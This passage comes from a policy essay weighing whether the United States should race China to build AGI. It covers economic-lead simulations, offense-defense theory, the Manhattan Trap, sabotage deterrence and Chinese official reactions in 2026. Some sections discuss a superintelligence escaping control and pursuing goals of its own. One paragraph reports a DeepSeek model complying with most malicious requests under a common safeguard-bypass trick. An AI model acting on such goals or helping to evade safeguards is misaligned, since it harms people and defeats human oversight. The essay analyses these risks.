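The lead shrinks if *rs* is greater than βρ and grows if *rs* is smaller. Suppose *r* and *s* are both 0.2, so *rs* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the leader gets further ahead, even though its technology is easy to copy. An intelligence explosion makes *r* negative, meaning the technology gap widens by itself, so the lead grows whatever the other values are.

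Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the full model, which also includes hardware and capital, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the follower was on course to catch up. In half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made this gap more likely, but by less than one might expect. It appeared in 42% of the runs with a three-month start and 60% of those with a two-year start.

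These shares depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not probabilities of dominance. Sytsma drew the growth rate of the technology gap evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's technology pulls away by itself. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others, and they produced 96% of all hundredfold gaps. Nearly all of that 5% came from leaders who spent their higher income on more hardware. Whether someone expects a lead to last should therefore depend mostly on whether they think AI will speed up its own development and whether the leader can keep the results to itself.

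Even the runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, much longer than Aschenbrenner's timescale of months, although a leader might need far less than a hundredfold advantage to be dangerous. A follower can use that time to respond, but its chances of success depend on what causes the gap. Sytsma tested a strong campaign to deny the leader technology and hardware once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The campaign prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

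Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" doesn't include the power to coerce anyone. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it, so it takes the third claim for granted.

### Who is first if nobody is in control?

If the winner can't control its AI, the winner's intentions hardly matter. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warn that a superintelligence might itself end up in the ruling position its builders wanted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage may be "a fundamentally flawed strategy", because the AI will probably have goals of its own. Aiming for one specific military capability might be much safer than building a superintelligence and deciding later what to do with it.

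A small calculation shows how the question depends on control. Let *U* be the value of an American win with AI under control, *C* the value of a Chinese one, and *p* the chance that the winner keeps control. If *p* is the same for both countries and loss of control is equally bad whoever causes it, the difference between an American and a Chinese win is

*p*(*U* − *C*).

This is zero if *p* is zero and rises to the full difference between the two countries' intentions as *p* approaches 1. So the people who worry least about alignment have the most reason to care who is first. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AGI whoever builds it has no reason to race, however much they dislike the Chinese government.

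The two countries may not be equally likely to keep control, however, and racing may change the odds. Suppose a controlled American win is worth 10, a controlled Chinese win 4 and loss of control −90. These numbers are only illustrative. The expected values are then:

| | 85% chance of keeping control | 90% chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is first** | −5.0 | 0 |
| **China is first** | −10.1 | −5.4 |

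If both countries have a 90% chance of building AGI safely, an American win is better by 5.4 points. If China's chance is only 85%, the advantage grows to 10.1 points. A small difference in care can therefore matter about as much as a large difference in values. But if the United States cuts corners to win and lowers its own chance to 85%, its win is worth barely more than a Chinese win at 90%.

There is good evidence that Chinese models have been easier to misuse than American ones. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release models as open weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.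 We can infer much less from this about whether China would lose control of a superintelligence, since a model can refuse to help criminals and still pursue its own aims.

China's political system could make the government either more or less likely to stop a dangerous AI project. A party preoccupied with keeping power has a selfish reason to fear an AI that might take it, and it already supervises its companies closely. Even someone who distrusts the party's motives could therefore expect it to stop such a project. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, and an engineer who goes public with a warning may be punished. American engineers can warn the press and Congress, though that doesn't guarantee anyone will act.

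### How much worse would a Chinese win be?

Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes three things people might mean by a Chinese victory. China might use AI to overthrow Western governments. It might become richer and more admired, so that other countries copy its institutions. Or it might merely become strong enough to stop the United States from overthrowing its government. Most American warnings suggest the first, which Panickssery considers unfounded on the grounds that China is not an aggressive nation. The third would frustrate some American ambitions but hardly threaten Americans' survival.

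This reassurance is weaker if AGI gives China a decisive advantage. China has so far acted in a world where other powers could resist or retaliate, and the fear is about what it would do if nobody could. Anthropic adds that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Powerful AI could remove that limit, and China already uses facial recognition and other surveillance on a huge scale in Xinjiang. A regime that no longer needed the loyalty of its police could also last much longer than earlier dictatorships.

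In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that who wins the race may matter less after a singularity, a change so great that nobody can picture what follows. He writes that Xi Jinping imprisoned Uyghurs because he feared a revolt, but that nobody could revolt against a ruler with such technology, who would therefore not need camps. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* also finds some common objections to the Chinese Communist Party less decisive in the long run than they seem. It takes a largely utilitarian view and grants that such a future looks considerably worse to people who value democracy or human rights for their own sake.

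Rulers may also repress people for reasons other than fear, such as wanting them to hold certain beliefs or live in a certain way, and complete security would make that easier to impose. Abundance doesn't prevent this, because people could be rich and still have no say in how they live and no way to change their government. Which country or company won might matter little if the winner were generous, but people would have to trust that winner forever.

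It also matters whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country might have a selfish reason to be first even if its victory were no better for the world. The moral case for an American victory has to show that people elsewhere would fare better too. Americans can reasonably point to elections, independent courts and a free press, which give the public some chance to correct a government that abuses its power. But these advantages help only if they survive the victory. If whoever holds office when AGI arrives can use it to stay in power, the public could not remove the winning government, whichever country won.

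### Better one company than another?

The same four claims apply to companies. The leading American developers are so close that the first to build AGI might be only weeks ahead of the next, which makes lasting dominance less likely unless progress becomes very fast. Few people would argue that one company deserves to dominate the others. Companies more often defend racing by saying they are more careful than whoever would otherwise win.

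A company that is safer than its competitors can still increase the overall risk by joining the race, so "better us than them" can be true and still be a poor reason to join. Suppose the existing companies would each have a 12% chance of losing control of the first AGI, and a careful newcomer would have an 8% chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its care lowers the overall risk by 1.3 percentage points. But if the added competition makes every company hurry, and this raises each one's risk by two points, the overall risk rises from 12% to 12.7%.

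The argument is stronger for a careful company that has already joined the race. If it quit, its competitors might not slow down, and its chance of winning would pass to them. A leading company can also publish safety research that others adopt. Amodei's call for pacing probably received more attention because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down.

Having a more careful company build AGI first helps only if that company stays more careful under pressure, and the record is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024 and reportedly broke a promise to give the team's work 20% of its computing power. In 2026, Anthropic, which many people regard as the more cautious company, dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. A company's present safety practices are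 therefore only a rough guide to how it would behave in the last months before AGI.

Companies also benefit when people treat a company's success as the nation's. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology firms have promoted the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, and OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances. Their commercial interest is a reason to ask whether a particular rule would make the country lose its lead or only cost a company money, though it doesn't make the claim about China false.

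Someone inside the winning country would also have to give the AI its orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of well-aligned AGI by a small group as a catastrophic risk. Better alignment doesn't remove this risk, since an obedient AI would obey that group too. The group could be a company's executives, or officials who had taken control of the company as its technology became vital to national security. Anthropic's argument about human enforcers also applies here. Soldiers, police and civil servants help protect democracies because they can refuse unlawful orders, and an AI that replaced them would have to be able to refuse too.

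## Does powerful AI favor attack or defense?

How much a country would suffer by coming second depends on what the winner's AI could do to it, which depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### The security dilemma

Scholars of international politics asked the same question about earlier weapons. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a country takes to make itself safer make other countries less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain felt threatened in turn.

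The dilemma is most severe for a country that could not survive a mistake about its rival. In a stag hunt, such a country gets a very low payoff if it restrains while the other side races. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. Jervis mentions the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe almost certain. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, as people now do about AGI.

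Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offense-defense balance, or whether attacking is cheaper and more effective than defending. The other is whether countries can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together they produce four situations:

| | Countries can tell defense from offense | Countries cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Aggression is tempting, but preparations give some warning | The most dangerous case, since any buildup looks like a threat |
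| **Defense has the advantage** | The safest case | Countries still alarm each other, but all can be fairly secure at once |

Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart, so it rates poorly on the second variable. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for hackers, and both uses run on the same chips. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because rivals could recognize the enormous data centers needed to build it. But recognizing the project would not reveal what its owner planned to do with the result. AI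 therefore probably belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and the offense-defense balance determines the row.

### Two conclusions from an offensive advantage

If powerful AI favors attack, being first is worth more, because the leader can coerce or disarm its rival and the rival can do little to stop it. This is the usual argument for racing.

But the follower can see this coming and may strike with hackers, saboteurs or missiles before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. The follower has more to fear when the leader stands to gain more, so the same offensive advantage is also an argument for restraint.

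Either argument can win, so knowing only that AI favors attack is not enough to choose between racing and restraint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that speeding up raises a country's chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points, and that finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second. The expected gain is 20. If speeding up also raises the chance of war by 3 percentage points, and the harm from a war is 500 on the same scale, the expected loss is 15, so racing is better. Now suppose attack becomes easier, which doubles the advantage of finishing first but raises the added chance of war to 10 percentage points. The expected gain is now 40 and the expected loss is 50, so restraint is better.

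Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed makes war more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how capable rivals are. A faster and more transparent race might shorten that period and help each side judge the other's capabilities. Brundage replies that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security, and that a state might strike if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument requires the race to be transparent as well as fast, but countries that expect AGI to be decisive have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

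A larger advantage for attack doesn't always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. Even a short war is a bad outcome, though, if it leaves one side permanently in charge.

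If defense has the advantage, a country can survive falling behind. It can spend months on safety testing, watch what its rival does and speed up later if it must. Its rival also has less reason to strike first. A defensive advantage therefore weakens one argument for restraint, the fear of provoking a war, but it weakens the argument for racing much more, because there is less to win. The choice then depends mainly on whether rushing would increase the danger of losing control of the AI.

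### How growing investment can reverse the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance between attack and defense can change when both sides invest more, though people often write as if a technology permanently favored one or the other. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, growing investment first helps the attacker and then the defender.

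A wall illustrates their explanation. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful. More generally, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defense until investment is high enough for the defender to fill them all.

Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them equally hard and independently. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't repaired. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker can expect to have 100*q*(1 − *q*) usable flaws. But many organizations are slow to install repairs. If they install a share *m* of them, the expected number is 100*q*(1 − *mq*).

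| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if users install every repair | Usable flaws if users install half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If flaws are repaired promptly, the attacker's advantage peaks when each side finds half of them, then falls as both find more. If users install only half the repairs or fewer, the attacker's advantage keeps growing as search tools improve. Even one usable flaw may be enough for a break-in, so the defender has to find and repair nearly all of them to be safe.

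*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about real companies. Large technology firms pay for the best available defense, and some of that protection reaches their customers. But many customers also run their own software and must pay to protect it. A defender that doesn't invest will lose to an attacker that does, even if defense has the advantage in theory.

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect every technology to follow this pattern. They think defense against drone swarms might, but missile defense probably won't. For AI, the pattern makes the pace of change important, because attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders may have to repair millions of computers or manufacture equipment. A short timeline could therefore leave the world in the phase that favors attack, even if defense would eventually have the advantage.

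### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the racers' own assumptions against them. Their argument has five steps:

1. **The prize.** The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene, and a way around nuclear deterrents.
2. **The players.** It also assumes that governments are rational, value their survival above all and understand what superintelligence would do. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.
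3. **War.** Under these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers and chip factories before the project succeeded.
4. **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. The sudden jump that makes the prize possible leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a race leaves less.
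5. **Concentration of power.** Even if the AI obeyed, the few people who commanded it would be stronger than every other institution in their own country.

The fifth step threatens the usual reason for wanting America to win, which is to protect liberal democracy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled such an AI, or how courts could enforce rulings against that agency.

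In their third and most original step, Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without provoking an attack. Rivals might not realize what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing, so the leader would have nobody to beat. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that large is hard to hide. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, but that would mean a very close race with no time for safety. Better security doesn't help much either. If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps pace, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

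Rendall and his coauthors give some reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and his coauthors also think a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They add that a race could increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, ends in war.

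Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the country that restrains, but their text makes clear that they mean the country that races.) With these payoffs, a country should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to restrain too. They therefore argue that even imperfect verification would be enough.

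The 11% figure assumes that a country loses little by restraining alone. If restraining alone scored −50 instead of 0, the country would need to be 86% confident. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments see being at an enemy's mercy as the worst outcome, so the higher figure may fit their premises better. They make a stronger case that mutual restraint could be stable than that countries could reach it with little trust.

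### Would leaders see the same dangers?

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where a government would race even though its citizens might not want it to. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which could mean human extinction. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

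Someone who thinks extinction is worse than domination may disagree. Count domination as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of *k*, and suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Building then has an expected loss of 0.1*k*. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1*k*), which is 0.18 + 0.02*k*. Building is better only if *k* is below 2.25. So a leader and a citizen who accept the same probabilities should disagree about building if the leader thinks extinction is twice as bad as domination and the citizen thinks it is three times as bad.

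Katzke and Futerman answer that cooperation doesn't require leaders to care about humanity as a whole. If both countries could be confident that neither would build, the 20% threat would disappear, and even a government that cared only about its own survival would want to avoid the 10% risk.

This argument works for the dangers of war and loss of control, which leaders share with everyone else. It is weaker for concentration of power. Citizens lose if a few people gain permanent control of the country, but a leader who expects to be one of those people may see that as a reason to hurry. The Manhattan Trap therefore gives a parliament or the public a stronger reason for restraint than it gives a ruler who expects to keep control of the AI.

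### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Fear that rivals would attack a threatening AI project might restrain everyone without a treaty. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training, go on to open cyberattacks on data centers or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centers.

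Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already in something like this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would trigger each response and by placing data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The scheme depends on a particular offensive advantage, which is that data centers are easier to disable than to protect. Jervis's theory allows for this, since countries can also be secure when neither can defend itself and each deters the other. Even AI that could produce powerful offensive weapons might therefore not lead to domination, provided that rivals could reliably stop anyone from building it. Deterrence would weaken if a country learned to hide its data centers or spread training across many sites.

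Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Nuclear missiles are visible on launch, but the approach of superintelligence may look like ordinary research. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants to repair the scheme rather than abandon it, has argued that using AI's self-improvement as the trigger would be too vague and would come too late.

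Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a government's rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The government's analysts would notice 90% of the time if it were, but would also raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it were not. Only about 27% of alarms would then be real. If the government attacked after every alarm, it would usually be attacking an ordinary AI project, but waiting for certainty might leave too little time to stop a real threat.

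Escalation is the other problem. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks: protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation and offering rewards for leaving the projects alone. Protection is expensive because an attacker can choose the weakest point. It is also a poor deterrent when an attack costs almost nothing to attempt, as some cyberattacks do. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which covert sabotage is meant to conceal. An attack open enough to be a clear warning is also more likely to start a war.

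Mueller adds that China might not want to sabotage American AI. If China planned to profit by following the United States, it would want to spy on American data centers and keep them running. The United States therefore couldn't count on Chinese threats to hold back American companies.

### Cyberattacks and AI-assisted defense

The jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 and the July attack on Hugging Face both show how much AI can now help attackers. But whether AI favors attack or defense also depends on how much more secure a network would be if its owners had already used equally good AI to protect it.

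Some evidence suggests that defenders benefit too. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defense research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding flaws may also help criminals exploit them, and leaves open whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

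Open models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months. When a closed model begins to find new kinds of flaws, defenders with access to it have about that long to repair them before anyone can download a similar model. That may be enough time for a software company but not for a hospital with old equipment. This is an argument for limiting the best hacking models to trusted users for a while, whether developers are racing or slowing down.

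### Biological weapons

Biology may favor attack more strongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that suggests offense already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. Having better AI may not help the defender much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If progress in such a field reaches a ceiling, followers will catch up and the leader will no longer have a better model.

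The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners found a smaller effect than many people feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use AI language models and half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

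The trial therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, and newer models are more capable than the mid-2025 models it used. It also tested only beginners, and AI might help a trained biologist much more. The trial didn't measure how much AI speeds up work on vaccines or the detection of outbreaks.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about governments. A state that released a pathogen would risk retaliation and would have to keep its own people from getting sick, but a lone attacker may not care about either danger. Building AGI before China would give the United States little protection against such a person, who could use an older model. An offensive advantage in biology is therefore a weaker argument for racing than one in war between states. Fearon thinks it might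 give the two governments a common interest in controlling access, as they had with nuclear weapons, though limits on biology would be harder to monitor and would block useful research.

### Nuclear retaliation

A country with a secure second-strike force can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after an enemy strikes first. As long as such forces survive, a country without AGI can still threaten an invader with unacceptable damage. Fearon cites North Korea, which has far fewer people and far less wealth than the United States but is fairly safe from invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

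To overcome this, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defense. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 50 targets would still have a 39% chance of missing at least one. With 200 targets, that rises to 87%.

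This calculation might not hold for a cyberattack on the system that commands the weapons, because one success might disable many of them at once. Fearon answers that countries can isolate these systems from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. An attacker could get past missile defenses by using decoys, unpredictable flight paths or underwater drones, or by smuggling bombs into the country in advance. Fearon can't rule out an AI that controls people's minds, but he notes that nuclear weapons would then be only one of many worries.

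These arguments are untested, and they are stronger for AI that resembles today's than for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Countries would also need time to adapt. Fearon admits that AI could weaken existing forces for a while, and that measures to restore them, such as programming missiles so that nobody could redirect them after launch, might be dangerous.

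Beliefs may matter as much as facts. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect the technology to do. Even if Fearon is right about China's missiles, Beijing might launch a preventive attack if it wrongly believed that American AI was about to neutralize them.

### Why one domain does not settle the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of opponents. Hacking a hospital, conquering Taiwan and destroying every Chinese submarine are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For conventional war, Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders, because better surveillance and targeting most endanger soldiers who have to cross open ground. He is less sure how it would affect cyberattacks.

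*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage an attack does and how easily one side can coerce the other. AI could change one of these without changing the others. For example, it could make cyberattacks more frequent without making any of them disastrous, or make a pandemic deadlier without giving any government a reason to start one.

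Averaging over the domains would also be misleading, because an attacker can choose where to strike. Strong defenses on land are little use against a pathogen. But a country that is weak in one domain can sometimes make up for it in another. Nuclear weapons can deter a government from a crippling cyberattack or an invasion if the victim knows who did it, but they can't deter an anonymous terrorist. On this evidence, a nuclear power has less reason to fear being conquered if it comes second in AI, and more reason to fear attackers whom neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

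## Would China answer restraint with restraint?

Even a country that could survive coming second has little reason to slow down if its rival simply takes the lead. When Johnson told reporters that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge, he assumed that China would carry on. Whether it would is really three questions:

1. Would China slow down if the United States did so alone?
2. Would China join an agreement that both sides could verify?
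3. Is China racing to build superintelligence in the first place?

People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. A Chinese engineer's angry reply to an American call for a slowdown is weak evidence of whether Beijing would sign a treaty on equal terms. A plan to put robots in hospitals suggests that the government has priorities other than superintelligence, but it might still refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centers.

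### Why China could refuse one offer and accept another

RAND's single-decision model can show how the answers differ. As before, the first country to build AGI gets 10, the second gets 2, and racing causes a shared harm *c*. Suppose China has a 15% chance of finishing first if both countries race or both hold back, and a 50% chance if it races while the United States holds back. These numbers are invented. The table gives China's expected payoff for three values of *c*.

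| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back, China races** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Both hold back, and China keeps its 15% chance** | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| **Both hold back on terms that leave China no chance of being first** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Both race** | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

At a harm of 2, China would exploit a one-sided American slowdown, because 4 is more than 3.2, but it would prefer either kind of agreement to a race, even an agreement that made it permanently second. At a harm of 1, it would accept an agreement that left its chances of coming first unchanged and reject one that ended them. It would match a one-sided slowdown only at a harm of 3.

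A government can refuse to follow an American slowdown and still want a treaty, although at a harm of 1 or 2 it would also be tempted to cheat. How China would respond depends on how much danger Beijing sees and what terms it is offered.

### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials and party media warned about AI repeatedly in 2026. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that hostile uses of AI could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he had in mind deepfakes that spread political rumors, foreign spies using AI to collect data, and countries using a lead in AI to impose technology controls. He didn't mention the American calls for a slowdown.

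Most of these dangers come from an enemy with better AI, and the obvious protection against them is better Chinese AI. They therefore do little to raise the shared harm *c*. Even if Chen's article shows that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, it gives no reason to expect restraint.

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, came closer to the dangers Amodei describes. In November, days before Xi Jinping met Trump, it published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Such an AI would threaten China no matter who built it, so leaders who believed the article would have a selfish reason to want an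 agreement. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean the looser "intelligence burst".

The clearest Chinese argument for slowing down came earlier, from someone less senior. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right than to rush humanity into danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English under the words "Better slow than sorry". Zeng thought a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without international cooperation. He wanted an international body that could enforce its decisions, and he placed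 more of the responsibility on the developed countries with the most advanced technology. The interview shows that a scientist can argue for slowing down in the party's newspaper, but not that the party agrees with him.

### What the two governments agreed

Trump's visit to Beijing in May led to the announcement of a new dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed on a formal dialogue, with a session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An opinion article in The Brussels Times notes that Xi repeated his principle that AI must stay under human control but did not agree to slow down. The governments also differed in how they described the term "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according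 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

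In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This fits what Trump and Bessent said but confirms neither the guardrails nor the military rule. The White House had not yet published its own written account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

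Even if the American version is accurate in every detail, a rule that a person must approve military strikes would leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they liked, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition. The talks are therefore weak evidence that China would sign an agreement about AI, but they provide no evidence that it would follow an American slowdown.

Observers disagree about how serious Beijing is about such talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects that it will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue combined with the greatest possible pressure through export controls. A delegation from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, came back more hopeful after six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April. The institute's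 *Ahead of Beijing* reports that the delegation found common ground on loss of control. But Chinese experts who agree to discuss that subject with foreign visitors probably worry about it more than most of their colleagues do.

### Chinese reactions to calls for pacing

Amodei's essay was poorly received in China. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Global Times. Global Times itself accused Amodei of proposing a quiet AI Cold War, according to a survey of Chinese responses in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

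Engineers were at least as annoyed. Lin Junyang, formerly the lead researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that Americans were telling Chinese developers to slow down just when they were trying to speed up. Ronny He of the Shanghai company MiniMax asked why the same people always got to define the game and change its rules. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Qwen, wrote that those who already have resources can afford a pause and those still building their careers cannot. (Zhang posted this on 11 September, a day before Amodei's essay, so he was objecting to the general idea and not to Amodei's plan.)

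These reactions were to the terms Amodei had offered, so they don't prove that China would never reciprocate. His essay combined pacing in the democracies with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation and theft, which he expected to slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. These terms are closest to the third row of the table above, where both sides hold back and China gives up its chance of being first. A government that put the shared harm below 1.2 would reject them but might well accept better ones.

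In Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, says China is definitely not ready to accept a slowdown on terms set by American companies, because it sees calls for one as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume.

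The reactions are better evidence of how China would respond if only the United States slowed down. None of them includes an offer to slow down too, and Exame reports that Chinese companies were accelerating their schedules. But the United States had not slowed down as a country, so China had nothing to match.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

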